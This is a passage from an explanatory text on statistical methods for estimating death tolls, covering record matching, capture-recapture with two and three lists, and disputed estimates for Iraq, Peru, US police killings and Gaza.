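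Loose rules produce more false matches. Sutherland and colleagues could not tell how many of the extra matches in their 200-metre squares were coincidences, and the risk was high because most violence happens at night and at weekends. One way to find out would be to move every ambulance date by exactly a week and run the matching again. Nearly all of the matches would then be coincidences, although the days of the week and the busy areas would be the same. If 34 percent of incidents matched with the real dates and 12 percent with the shifted ones, the true share t could be estimated from

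0.34 = t + (1 − t) × 0.12

which gives t = 0.25. The calculation assumes that an incident without a true match is as likely to find a coincidental one as the incidents in the shifted data.

In Iraq, the choice of matching rules changed the result far more than that. Carpenter and colleagues found 17 percent of the single killings from the military logs in Iraq Body Count's list, while Iraq Body Count found 74 percent of the single killings that the logs categorized as civilian. In *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, Patrick Ball and Megan Price of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group conclude that Carpenter's team probably missed some true matches and that Iraq Body Count probably accepted false ones.

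The main difficulty was entries that combined several killings. One entry on Iraq Body Count's list recorded 35 unnamed bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006. The military had 27 separate logs for that date and city, which also totalled 35 bodies. Iraq Body Count treated them as the same deaths. The equal totals make this plausible, but some of the bodies in the logs could be people the news reports never counted. Ball and Price think that, in general, some of the killings in such logs match the combined entry and others do not. Members of Iraq Body Count disagree with their conclusions.

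Carpenter's team used a less detailed version of the logs, published by the *Guardian*, which left out information such as whether a body had gone to a morgue. Without that information, it was very hard to match a killing to a morgue's monthly total. Ball and Price suggest reading the 17 percent as the share of single killings that appear on the list as separate incidents, leaving aside the combined entries.

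Matching errors could therefore explain part of the gap between small and large events, since a killing of one unnamed person is much harder to match than a famous bombing, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Iraq Body Count also found a lower match rate for small incidents, and Ball and Price found further evidence without matching the list to the military logs. In the months for which they had complete information, events with one victim had an average of 2.8 sources, compared with 12.5 for events with 15 or more victims. If small events usually get few reports, they are probably also more likely than large events to get none.

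Better data would have prevented much of the dispute. Ball and Price's group uses a record of a death only if it has the victim's name, the date and the place. Names also make invented deaths easier to detect, because local people can say whether they recognise anyone on the list. But this rule leaves out every unidentified victim. A researcher who must work with unnamed incidents should set combined entries aside and publish the match rate under both a strict and a loose rule, so readers can see how much of the apparent undercount depends on the matching.

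## Estimating the events that no record contains

The village leaders reported 60 attacks and the newspapers reported 50. Of these, 30 are on both lists, so the two lists together contain 80 different attacks. Capture-recapture estimates how many attacks are on neither list. Biologists use this method to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. The method can be applied to two lists of almost anything, from killings to the websites that AI agents have used, but the estimate depends on assumptions that are often false.

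### From two lists to a total

Suppose that a newspaper report makes an attack neither more nor less likely to be on the leaders' list. The leaders reported 30 of the 50 attacks in the newspapers, or 60 percent, so they should also have reported about 60 percent of all attacks. Since they reported 60 attacks, there must have been about 60 / 0.6 = 100. For lists of n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> events with m events on both, the estimated total is

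N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 80 of these attacks, which leaves 20 on neither list. The same number comes from multiplying the attacks that only the leaders reported by those that only the newspapers reported, then dividing by the attacks on both lists: 30 × 20 / 30 = 20.

When the overlap is small, this formula tends to overestimate the total, and it gives no answer if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's correction reduces the first problem and removes the second:

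N = (n<sub>1</sub> + 1)(n<sub>2</sub> + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 51 / 31 − 1 ≈ 99

Its standard error is the square root of

(n<sub>1</sub> + 1)(n<sub>2</sub> + 1)(n<sub>1</sub> − m)(n<sub>2</sub> − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2))

which is about 7.8 here. The approximate 95 percent interval is therefore 84 to 115. Some researchers prefer an interval that extends further upwards, because the total cannot be below the 80 attacks already on the lists but could be far above it. One common version gives 89 to 121. Both intervals cover only chance variation, so they can be badly wrong if the assumptions fail.

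Chance matters much more when there are few matches. If the lists had 12 and 10 attacks with two in common, the simple formula would give a total of 60. One more match would reduce it to 40, and one fewer would raise it to 120.

The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Both lists come from the same fixed set of real events. They cover the same place and period, use the same definition and contain no false reports.
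2. The researcher has matched the entries correctly.
3. Being on one list does not change an event's chance of being on the other.
4. Every event has the same chance of getting onto a given list. That chance can differ between the lists, as it does here (60 percent for the leaders and 50 percent for the newspapers).

False reports and missed matches both make the estimate too high. If 10 of the leaders' 60 reports are false and match nothing in the newspapers, the formula should use 50 reports instead of 60, which gives a total of 83. If the researcher misses six of the 30 true matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 60 × 50 / 24 = 125, and the estimated number of attacks on neither list rises from 20 to 39.

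### Prominent and obscure events

The last two assumptions usually fail together, because some events are easier for everyone to learn about. Suppose 100 attacks took place. Forty were prominent, such as bombings in the provincial capital, and each had a 0.9 chance of entering each list. The other 60 were obscure, and each had a 0.3 chance. The expected numbers are as follows.

| | Attacks | On first list | On second list | On both | On neither |
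|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prominent** | 40 | 36 | 36 | 32.4 | 0.4 |
| **Obscure** | 60 | 18 | 18 | 5.4 | 29.4 |
| **All** | 100 | 54 | 54 | 37.8 | 29.8 |

The formula gives 54 × 54 / 37.8, or about 77. The two lists contain about 70 attacks between them, so the estimate accounts for only seven of the 30 that are on neither. The compilers did not copy from each other, but the lists overlap heavily because both consist mostly of prominent attacks. This overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

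This is a form of list dependence. Dependence is positive when being on one list makes an event more likely to be on the other, and it makes the estimate too low. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) gives other causes, such as two lists drawing on the same documents or both relying on people who trust the government. Dependence can also be negative. If one group of monitors works in the north of a country and another in the south, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

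Positive dependence seems more common. In their paper for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum and Ball found it in 68 percent of their comparisons between lists of killings in Syria and 93 percent in Kosovo, with Sierra Leone, Colombia and Guatemala in between. A two-list estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, provided false reports and missed matches are rare.

One remedy is to stratify the events, dividing them into groups with similar chances of being recorded and estimating each group separately. In the example, the prominent attacks give 36 × 36 / 32.4 = 40 and the obscure ones 18 × 18 / 5.4 = 60, so the total is the correct 100. But the researcher has to know which attacks were prominent. Real lists may give only the district and the number of dead, which can be a poor guide, because the killing of a well-known politician in a village may be more prominent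 than a shooting in the capital. Smaller groups also have fewer matches, so each estimate is less precise.

### Adding a third list

A researcher cannot tell from two lists alone whether they are dependent. That would require knowing how many events are on neither list, which is the number the researcher is trying to estimate. A third list supplies part of that number by recording some of the events that the first two missed. Suppose an aid agency has its own list of 48 attacks in the province.

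| | Leaders and newspapers | Leaders only | Newspapers only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On the agency's list** | 16 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| **Not on the agency's list** | 14 | 18 | 12 | unknown |

The top row is complete, so the researcher can measure the dependence between the leaders' list and the newspapers in that row. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which here is (16 × 12) / (12 × 8) = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the two lists were independent.

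In the bottom row, independence would imply 18 × 12 / 14, or about 15, unrecorded attacks. If the odds ratio is 2 there as well, the estimate doubles to about 31. The three lists contain 92 attacks, so the estimated total is 123, compared with an estimate of 100 from the leaders and newspapers alone.

Log-linear models extend this calculation to any number of lists, and researchers have used them for deaths in Gaza. The logarithm of the expected number of events in each cell is a sum:

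log(expected number) = baseline + a term for each list the event is on + a term for each pair of those lists

The pair terms represent dependence between lists. With two lists, the model has four terms but only three observed numbers, so it has no unique solution. With three lists, it has seven terms and seven observed numbers, so it can reproduce the numbers exactly, which leaves no data to test it. With four lists, it has 11 terms and 15 observed numbers, which is enough to test the model.

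A model that fits perfectly can still give the wrong total. If a third list also included each prominent attack with probability 0.9 and each obscure one with probability 0.3, the three-list model would estimate about 148 attacks instead of 100, whereas the two-list estimate was too low. The three-list estimate is too high because the model assumes that the odds ratio between two of the lists is the same whether or not an attack is on the remaining list. In fact, the ratio is 5.7 among attacks on that list and only 1.7 among the others.

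Adding more lists cannot solve the problem entirely. Suppose another 50 attacks took place in a valley that no reporter, village leader or aid worker could reach. These attacks would not change any number in the table, so every model would give the same estimate with or without them. The overlaps cannot rule out a gap that all the lists share, so researchers need other evidence, such as a visit to the valley.

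### Deaths during arrest in the United States

In 2003, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics began a programme to record every death during an arrest by state or local police. A coordinator in each state collected the cases. Police forces also report killings by their officers to the FBI in its Supplementary Homicide Reports, but reporting is voluntary, and some states sent nothing in some years.

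In *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015) compared the killings by police recorded in the two systems for 2003 to 2009 and 2011. They made a separate estimate for each age and ethnic group and added up the results.

| | Killings | Share of estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| In both systems | 1,681 | 23% |
| In the arrest programme only | 1,939 | 26% |
| In the FBI reports only | 1,704 | 23% |
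| In neither (estimated) | 2,103 | 28% |
| **Total** | **7,427** | **100%** |

The arrest programme captured about 49 percent of the killings, and the FBI's reports captured 46 percent. The programme's coverage rose from about 42 percent in 2003 to 69 percent in 2011.

The researchers could not match the records by name, so they considered only pairs with the same police force, sex and year, then compared dates, ages and ethnic groups. When a case had several possible partners, or a doubtful one, a computer chose at random whether to link it and to which, with better-fitting pairs more likely to be chosen. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. The estimated coverage varied by less than two percentage points, but every repetition used the same rules, so the small variation does not show that the matches were right.

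About 1,112 of the 1,681 matches met a strict standard, with the same ethnic group, dates within 30 days and ages within five years. If these were the only genuine matches, the simple formula would give about 11,000 killings. The researchers may also have missed true matches. Most of the arrest programme's unmatched cases had no FBI record with the same force, year and sex, so a wrong code for the police force would have been enough to prevent two records of the same death from being matched.

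Banks and colleagues treat 49 percent as the best case for the programme, because the formula tends to give too low a total when some killings are harder to record than others. This holds only if they missed few true matches. Their worst case is 36 percent, which would put the total at about 9,900. For this figure, they assume that police forces missing from both systems had as many killings as those that appeared in at least one. This probably overcorrects. Forces that appeared in both systems averaged 5.2 killings, while those that appeared in only one averaged 1.5, and the missing forces are probably more like the second group.

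Lum and Ball thought that the lists were positively dependent. By 2011, coordinators in 26 states relied mainly or entirely on news reports to find cases, and a killing prominent enough to make the news may also be more likely to reach the FBI. They could not estimate the dependence from only two lists, so they borrowed odds ratios from their work on killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where they had at least three lists. Their adjusted estimate was about 10,000 killings, 47 percent of which were in neither system.

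In *How many police homicides in the US?*, Ball and Lum consider Colombia the closest comparison, because the lists there include one from the national police and another based partly on media reports. The middle half of the Colombian odds ratios gives totals from 7,931 to 13,965. The median total, 10,091, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. The direction of the correction is more convincing than its size, because the range is wide and American police records may not overlap in the same way as records from a civil war.

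Official lists can also omit the same events. In some American counties, the sheriff is also the coroner and so certifies the deaths of people killed by his own deputies. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) compares neighbouring counties and finds 46 percent more underreported police killings where law enforcement can certify the cause of death. Officials had most often reclassified these killings as homicides in undetermined circumstances. If neither the police nor the coroner records a death as a police killing, comparing their records will not reveal the omission.

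A list from the press is a better check, since reporters do not rely on the sheriff's certificate. A study led by the Harvard doctoral student Justin Feldman compared death certificates with the *Guardian*'s list of police killings (Medical Xpress, 2017). Press lists also have gaps, but for different reasons.

### Searching the press first

The Bureau suspended the arrest programme in 2014 and tried a new design the following year. Staff searched the press for deaths, then asked police forces and medical examiners to confirm each one and add any that were missing. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16* (Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, 2016) reports that software sorted more than two million articles in about a year, and that reviewers read the 250,000 or so that seemed most relevant.

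The search found 379 possible deaths from June to August 2015, including suicides, accidents, deaths from illness and killings by police.

| Response from police and medical examiners | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, with no denial | 298 |
| Confirmed by one office and denied by the other | 32 |
| Denied by one office, with no reply from the other | 26 |
| No reply from either | 21 |
| Denied by both, because the person was alive | 2 |

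The press was sometimes right even when an office denied a case. In 24 of the 60 cases with a denial, the office said it had no record of the person. In about 15, the office did not think the death met the definition, but public information showed that it did. The Bureau therefore removed only the two people who were alive.

The offices added 48 deaths, which brought the total to 425. Only two of the 48 were homicides, and most of the rest were accidents or suicides. The press search had found 268 of the 270 known homicides, but it may have found less than 99 percent of all homicides, because the Bureau had surveyed only offices connected with a death already in the news, and those offices saw the press list before they answered. A police force whose only killing never reached the press would not have received the questionnaire. For the same reasons, it would be wrong to put the two sets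 of deaths into the capture-recapture formula. The Bureau later surveyed other offices, but these figures do not include their answers.

The Bureau used the press search and the deaths that offices added to estimate that about 1,900 people died during arrest in a year. If the share of homicides was the same as in the three summer months, police killed about 1,200 of them. The 2015 assessment's total of 7,427 averages 928 a year, and Lum and Ball's 10,000 averages 1,250. The new figure is closer to Lum and Ball's, which supports their view that the original estimate was too low, but only weakly, because the number of killings may have risen between the two periods.

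### Peru: 69,000 deaths or 48,000

Peru's truth and reconciliation commission investigated the conflict of 1980 to 2000 between the Peruvian state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. It had records of about 25,000 deaths, and the state was responsible for more of these than the Shining Path was. In 2003, the commission's analysts estimated that about 69,000 people had died in total and that the Shining Path had killed 31,331 of them, more than the state had.

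The analysts combined the commission's own data with five other databases and divided the country into 59 areas. The other databases contained few killings by the Shining Path, so in 50 areas the overlap was too small to estimate these killings directly. The analysts instead estimated the killings by all perpetrators together and subtracted their estimate of those by the state.

This assumes that both estimates are accurate enough for their difference to be useful. Suppose the estimate for an area is 1,000 deaths in total, with a standard error of 100, and 600 deaths caused by the state, with a standard error of 80. If the errors are independent, the remaining 400 have a standard error of about 128, which is 32 percent of the estimate, compared with 10 percent for the total. Pooling the perpetrators also creates the problem of mixing prominent and obscure events, because killings by the state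 were much more likely to appear on several lists.

The economist Silvio Rendon had already argued that the data were too sparse. In *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties*, he pointed out that many of the killings appeared in only one source. In 2019, he estimated Shining Path killings directly in the nine areas with enough overlap and extended the results to the other 50. His total for the whole conflict was about 48,000, and his main estimate for the Shining Path was 18,341.

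Two of the commission's analysts, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied that the nine areas were not a fair sample. An area qualified only if its lists overlapped, and a large overlap leads to a low estimate. Suppose an area had 100 killings, and each of two independent lists contains 10 of them. On average, one killing will be on both lists. If two are on both, the estimate is 50. If none are, there is no estimate and the area drops out. Among many such areas, those that remain will have an average estimate of about 79, even though each had 100 killings.

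Manrique-Vallier and Ball also tested the direct method in Chungui, a district with an unusually good extra database. When they left that database out, they estimated 206 killings by the Shining Path, although the full data already contained 422. This is strong evidence that the method can fail badly, but it comes from one district.

They then added a victim census that a Peruvian government ministry had published in 2006. Together with the commission's data, it brought the number of recorded Shining Path victims to 17,687. That was more than the 15,089 in one version of Rendon's estimate, so they called his results impossible.

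Rendon answered that the merged data were provisional, and that 17,687 was much closer to his main estimate of 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331. He also defended his choice of areas. The nine contained 44 percent of the recorded Shining Path killings and covered five of the country's seven regions, and his estimates for the other areas were higher than for these nine.

The comparison with 17,687 is less favourable to Rendon than he suggests, because that figure counts only victims already on record and the true total should be higher. If the total were 18,341, the two datasets together would have missed fewer than 4 percent of victims. Yet the commission's data omitted 8,351 of the victims in the ministry's census.

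The overlap between the two datasets also points to a higher number. The commission's data contain 9,336 Shining Path victims and the ministry's 12,442, with 4,091 in both. The two-list formula gives about 28,400. It would give Rendon's figure only if there were about 6,300 true matches, about one and a half times as many as Manrique-Vallier and Ball found. This check is rough because the lists may be dependent and may attribute the same killing to different sides.

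None of this proves that the commission's method was sound. Rendon showed that its models predicted negative numbers of killings for some combinations of lists in 26 areas, and that only one of 58 areas met all the analysts' own standards. Manrique-Vallier and Ball accepted that the original study had limitations and said they had been working on improvements for several years.

Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont (2019), in *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict*, instead added the ministry's data as a seventh list and used a model that sorts killings into hidden groups, each with its own chances of appearing on each list. This is similar to stratifying by prominence, but doesn't require knowing in advance which killings were prominent. The model also allows for killings whose perpetrator is unknown. The extra list gives the model more overlaps, but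 the estimate would still miss killings that had no chance of reaching any of the seven lists.

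## Deciding which source is wrong when survey and records disagree

Researchers can also estimate a death toll by asking a random sample of households who has died. In Iraq and Gaza, such surveys gave totals far above the existing records. The gap alone does not show which source is wrong, because the records may have missed deaths and the surveys may have counted too many, and both probably happened in Iraq.

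### How 300 deaths became 601,000

Visiting thousands of scattered houses in a country at war would be slow and dangerous, so interviewers visit groups of neighbouring houses, called clusters. In *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, Burnham, Lafta and colleagues (2006) divided 50 clusters among Iraq's provinces in proportion to population. For each cluster they picked a place at random, then a main street, then a residential street crossing it, then a house. Iraqi doctors started with that household and continued to its neighbours until they had interviewed 40 households.

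The researchers dropped three clusters that interviewers had placed in the wrong province. The other 47 contained 1,849 households and 12,801 people, who reported 300 violent deaths between the invasion in March 2003 and the middle of 2006. That is 7.2 per 1,000 people per year, or about 620,000 deaths among the 26.1 million people in the surveyed provinces over about 3.3 years. The researchers calculated each part of the period separately, subtracted the pre-war rate, and got an estimate of 601,027.

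Each violent death in the sample represents about 2,000 in the country. Neighbours often die in the same attack, so the estimate is less precise than one would expect from the number of interviews. If the 300 deaths had been independent, the 95 percent interval would have been about 533,000 to 669,000. The published interval, which allows for clustering, is 426,369 to 793,663.

### Three totals for Iraq

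A second survey, by Iraqi ministries and the World Health Organization, reached 9,345 households in clusters of about ten. *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group, 2008) reports the survey's estimate of 151,000 violent deaths, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. Iraq Body Count's list, compiled from press reports, had 47,668.

| | Burnham's survey | Family health survey | Press count |
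|---|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths, March 2003 to June 2006 | 601,027 | 151,000 | 47,668 |
| Iraqi combatants | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Deaths per day, March 2003 to April 2004 | 231 | 128 | 43 |
| Deaths per day, May 2004 to May 2005 | 491 | 115 | 32 |
| Deaths per day, June 2005 to June 2006 | 925 | 126 | 55 |
| Share of deaths in Baghdad | 26% | 54% | 60% |

*The daily figures for Burnham's survey use the Study Group's population estimates and add up to somewhat more than 601,027.*

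The demographer Beth Daponte, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, calls the press count a "roster". It lists only confirmed deaths and leaves out combatants, so it should be lower than either survey. But the two surveys cover the same period and both include combatants, so differences in definition cannot explain why one total is four times the other.

The surveys nearly agree on non-violent deaths, with 416 a day in Burnham's and 372 in the other. A wrong population figure would have affected these deaths too, so the gap in violent deaths must come from something specific to them. That gap grows over time. Burnham's daily figure for violent deaths is 1.8 times the other survey's in the first period and 7.3 times in the last. The gap is also much larger outside Baghdad. The shares in the table imply about 156,000 violent deaths in Baghdad in Burnham's survey and 82,000 in the other,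 compared with 445,000 and 69,000 in the rest of Iraq.

Burnham and colleagues' daily figure quadrupled between the first and last periods, while the press figure rose by 28 percent. They nevertheless thought their trend closely followed the press count.

The family health survey has serious problems of its own. Its interviewers could not safely visit 115 of 1,086 clusters, most of them in Anbar province and Baghdad. The Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group filled these gaps using the geographical pattern in Iraq Body Count's data, which raised the violent death rate from 0.80 to 1.09 per 1,000 people per year. It then assumed that households had left out 35 percent of deaths, which raised the rate to 1.67. These two adjustments account for more than half of the survey's estimate of 151,000 violent deaths. The first adjustment also makes the survey agree more closely with Iraq Body Count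 on Baghdad's share of the deaths.

The 35 percent figure is partly guesswork. The survey's pre-war adult death rates were so far below those of neighbouring countries that families may have left out more than half of adult deaths from those years. Burnham's pre-war rate of 5.5 deaths per 1,000 people was much closer to other estimates. The Study Group concedes that families might have left out up to half of the violent deaths after the invasion, but that would raise its total to only about 197,000, a third of Burnham's.

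### If 601,000 people had died violently

Another way to test a survey is to assume it is right and work out what other records should exist. Burnham's interviewers asked to see a death certificate for 545 of the 629 deaths in their sample, which included deaths before the invasion. Families produced one for 501 of those 545, or 92 percent. This is good evidence that families did not invent the deaths, provided the interviewers recorded the certificates honestly. But it also implies that Iraqi officials issued certificates for hundreds of thousands of violent deaths.

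From June 2005 to June 2006, the survey's violent death rate was 12.0 per 1,000 people.

violent deaths in a year = 26.1 million × 12.0 / 1,000 ≈ 313,000

deaths with a certificate = 313,000 × 0.92 ≈ 288,000

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Difficulties Counting Iraq's War Dead*, the United Nations counted 34,452 civilians killed in 2006, using information from hospitals, morgues, municipalities and the Interior Ministry. If Burnham's survey is right, that count included only about one in eight of the certified deaths.

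Even on assumptions more favourable to the survey, the UN count would have missed more than three-quarters of the certified deaths. The bottom of the survey's confidence interval is 7.2 deaths per 1,000, or about 188,000 deaths. If every death for which interviewers saw no certificate had none, including those they never asked about, 80 percent of the deaths, or about 150,000, were certified. The family health survey's estimate of 126 deaths a day would mean about 42,000 certificates a year at the 92 percent rate, and the UN count would have included about 81 percent of them. These comparisons are rough because the UN counted only civilians and its year began about six months later.

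Dardagan, Sloboda and Dougherty, members of Iraq Body Count, made a similar argument in *Reality checks* (2006), within days of the survey's publication. They added that the estimate implied that at least 800,000 people had been seriously wounded in two years, and that fewer than a tenth of them had received any hospital treatment. The argument about injuries is weaker than the one about certificates because it depends on how many people are wounded for each one killed. Gunfire caused 56 percent of the violent deaths in Burnham's sample, and some of these seem to have been executions, which leave few people wounded.

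Burnham and colleagues had expected a large gap between survey and records. Apart from Bosnia, they knew of no conflict in which routine records had captured more than 20 percent of the deaths that surveys found. In Guatemala, newspapers had reported less than 5 percent of political killings in the most violent years. They also argued that Iraq's official system was poor even before the war, since it had recorded only about 40,000 deaths in 2002. At 5 deaths per 1,000 people, a country of 24 million should have had about 120,000. Dardagan and colleagues replied that the rate of 5 per 1,000 was only a projection.

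Even if officials recorded only a third of deaths, both in 2002 and during the war, they would have recorded about 104,000 of the 313,000, three times the UN figure. The comparison with Guatemala is also weak, because reporters may never hear of a killing, but officials must know about a death to issue a certificate for it. Either most certificates never reached the offices that compiled the totals, or fewer families had certificates than the interviewers recorded, or the survey's estimate is much too high.

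Researchers could have narrowed down which source was wrong by checking hospital and mortuary registers for some of the deaths on the 501 certificates. But interviewers had recorded only whether a certificate was present, and the researchers had promised families not to collect identifying details, so outsiders had no names to look up.

### Main streets and missing forms

Critics of the survey also objected to how it selected houses. The published method reached only residential streets that crossed a main street. If patrols, markets and car bombs made these streets more dangerous than others, the survey would overestimate deaths. The interviewers had decided against using GPS devices to select houses more randomly because they feared that people would think they were marking targets for air strikes or carrying detonators.

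The choice of streets may have raised the estimate, but probably not fourfold, from 151,000 deaths to 601,000. If a fifth of Iraqis lived on streets that could be sampled, the violent death rate there would have to be 16 times the rate elsewhere to explain the whole gap. If a quarter or more lived on such streets, no difference in risk would be large enough. The method was also the same in Baghdad, where the two surveys differ much less. Car bombs, which might be expected to hit busy streets most, caused only 18 percent of the violent deaths even in the last period.

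The way the fieldwork was done raises more serious doubts. Interviewers could move to another location if they felt unsafe, and Burnham and his colleagues acknowledged that interviewers might have been drawn to badly affected houses, although they had no evidence of this. In 2009, the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic facts about the survey's methods. His university, Johns Hopkins, suspended him because the survey had collected information that identified respondents, which he had promised it would not do. The university did not investigate separate evidence that some of the data were fabricated.

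This account of the fieldwork comes from *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, in which Spagat (2024) reviews six surveys and Iraq Body Count. He concludes that the better sources agree closely, while three seriously flawed surveys give results far outside the range of the others. Spagat is not neutral, since he has criticised high estimates for Iraq for years and has worked with a member of Iraq Body Count. But the differences by region and period, which readers can check for themselves, support his view of Burnham's survey.

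In *Conflict Deaths in Iraq*, Spagat and Dougherty (2010) compared results by region to test an estimate from the British polling firm ORB, which had announced 1.2 million deaths in 2007 and later lowered the figure to one million. Four central provinces accounted for more than 80 percent of the estimated deaths. When Spagat and Dougherty compared three of ORB's polls, they found irregularities in the data from those provinces.

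A later survey that Burnham co-authored also found that violence caused a smaller share of deaths. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) recorded 72 violent deaths out of 383, or 19 percent, compared with 48 percent in the 2006 sample. The later survey covered several quieter years, which explains part of the difference.

Burnham's total is probably much too high, although it is unclear whether the main cause was the choice of houses, the interviewing or fabrication. The press count is too low, and Iraq Body Count itself wrote in 2006 that substantially more people had died than anyone had recorded. The figure of 151,000 could still be wrong, because so much of it comes from adjustments.

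### Gaza: putting three counts on the same dates

Gaza's health ministry, part of the territory's Hamas-run government, recorded 49,090 violent deaths from the start of the war with Israel on 7 October 2023 to 5 January 2025. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) used a household survey and estimated 75,200 violent deaths over the same period. In 2025, Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury up to 30 June 2024.

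These totals cannot be compared directly because the capture-recapture estimate ends six months earlier. Spagat and colleagues calculate that the ministry's figure was 39.1 percent below that estimate for the same dates, so the ministry had recorded about 39,100 deaths by the end of June, about 80 percent of its January total. If the ministry missed the same share of deaths before and after June, the same ratio can be used to convert the other two totals.

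| | To 30 June 2024 | To 5 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | about 39,100 | 49,090 |
| Capture-recapture | 64,260 (55,298–78,525) | about 80,600, converted |
| Household survey | about 59,900, converted | 75,200 (63,600–86,800) |

On the same dates, the two estimates differ by only about 7 percent, and each lies well within the other's 95 percent interval.

Some news reports compared different periods. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described the estimate of 64,260 deaths as about 41 percent higher than a ministry count of over 46,000. Jamaluddine's university, LSHTM, had said the ministry missed about 41 percent of the deaths, which implies a count of about 38,000 at the end of June, so the 46,000 must include later deaths. If a count misses 41 percent of deaths, the true total is about 70 percent higher than the count, not 41 percent.

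Some reports combined violent and non-violent deaths. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that the household survey had found more than 80,000 deaths, which probably includes the 8,540 non-violent deaths above the number expected in peacetime. Khatib, McKee and Yusuf (2024), in *Counting the dead in Gaza*, had projected that indirect deaths, such as those from disease, could outnumber violent ones four to one. The survey found about one excess non-violent death for every nine violent ones, though the ratio has probably risen since, because conditions became much worse and Gaza City was in famine by August 2025.

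### Is the ministry's count inflated?

The Gaza Ministry of Health's record in earlier wars suggests that Hamas has not inflated its death counts, though some critics suspect it has. Huynh, Chin and Spiegel note in *No evidence of inflated mortality reporting from the Gaza Ministry of Health* that the ministry's totals had differed from the UN's by between 1.5 and 3.8 percent, and from Israel's by 8 percent in the 2014 war. But those wars did far less damage to the hospitals that supply the data, so the ministry's counts could have become less accurate even if it is honest.

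A senior Israeli officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the ministry's figures were broadly accurate, according to Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims*. The army later said this did not reflect official data.

There is also evidence that the list is incomplete. In May 2024, about 30 percent of the 35,091 deaths in the ministry's total had no identified victim. Airwars, which documents civilian deaths, compared victims' names from public sources with the official lists (Airwars, *Civilian Casualties*). *Counting the dead in Gaza* reports that Airwars found identifiable victims missing from those lists.

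The capture-recapture study is poor evidence against inflation of the ministry's count, because two of its three lists came from the ministry, and false entries in them could have raised the estimate. The estimate also depends on the statistical model. Plausible models give intervals that together run from 47,457 to 88,332, all above the ministry's count for the same period. In JNS's *Evidence of bias in journal piece on Gaza war deaths, scholars say*, one academic calls the study "data torturing" and accuses its authors of anti-Israel opinion, but such opinions would not show that the calculation is wrong.

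The household survey is better evidence because it did not use the ministry's list of deaths. Interviewers visited 2,000 households at 200 sites between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They first listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, then asked what had happened to each person, which made it harder for respondents to include the deaths of relatives who lived elsewhere. The sample included 393 violent deaths, so each represents about 190 deaths in the estimate, compared with about 2,000 in Burnham's survey.

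Women, children and people over 64 made up 56.2 percent of the violent deaths in the survey and 54.0 percent in the ministry's records. The ministry therefore seems to have missed deaths across the population rather than mainly in one of these groups.

### Two unusual teams

In 2026, the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin challenged the survey in a letter to the journal that published it. According to Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting*, they argue that interviewers covered only small parts of their assigned areas and may have counted some deaths twice.

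The critics' most specific objection, made in The Jewish Chronicle, is that two of the ten field teams recorded unusually many deaths and household averages of 2.8 and 3.7 people, compared with 5.5 across Gaza. Children made up 19 and 28 percent of these households, compared with about half of the population. Without the two teams, the estimate falls by more than a fifth, and the critics say the ministry's figure is then within the margin of error.

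In their published paper, Spagat and colleagues tested leaving out the team that recorded the most deaths, which lowered the estimate to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100). That team had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to families with casualties, and its results were similar whether or not a supervisor was present. The researchers also weighted the sample to correct for its many small households, which helped lower the estimate from 85,200 to 75,200.

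Leaving out teams because they found many deaths will lower an estimate even if their work was perfect. The unusual household sizes are a better reason to exclude them, since they do not depend on the number of deaths. A fair test would set a limit for household size and leave out every team beyond it, including any that found few deaths. Leaving out the two teams would lower the estimate by a fifth, to about 60,000, which is still well above the ministry's count of 49,090. The ministry's undercount would then be about 18 percent instead of 35 percent, and much less certain.

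The critics also compared the survey with prison records. Of the 9,729 household members in the sample, 52 were reported to be in prison, which would mean about 12,000 people across Gaza before weighting. BFHU's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey in The Lancet* reports that this estimate does not match independent figures for detainees. The comparison is a legitimate test, but families may not know whether a missing relative is in prison or dead, and detention figures may also be incomplete.

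Before the letter, Spagat (2025) called a critique by DellaPergola "error-laden and internally contradictory". He also argued there that early publication without peer review is normal in science, but that argument is not about the two teams. His group did publish its data and code, described in the *Gaza Mortality Survey* repository, so other researchers can recalculate the estimate without those teams. Burnham's refusal to answer questions made this kind of check much harder in Iraq.

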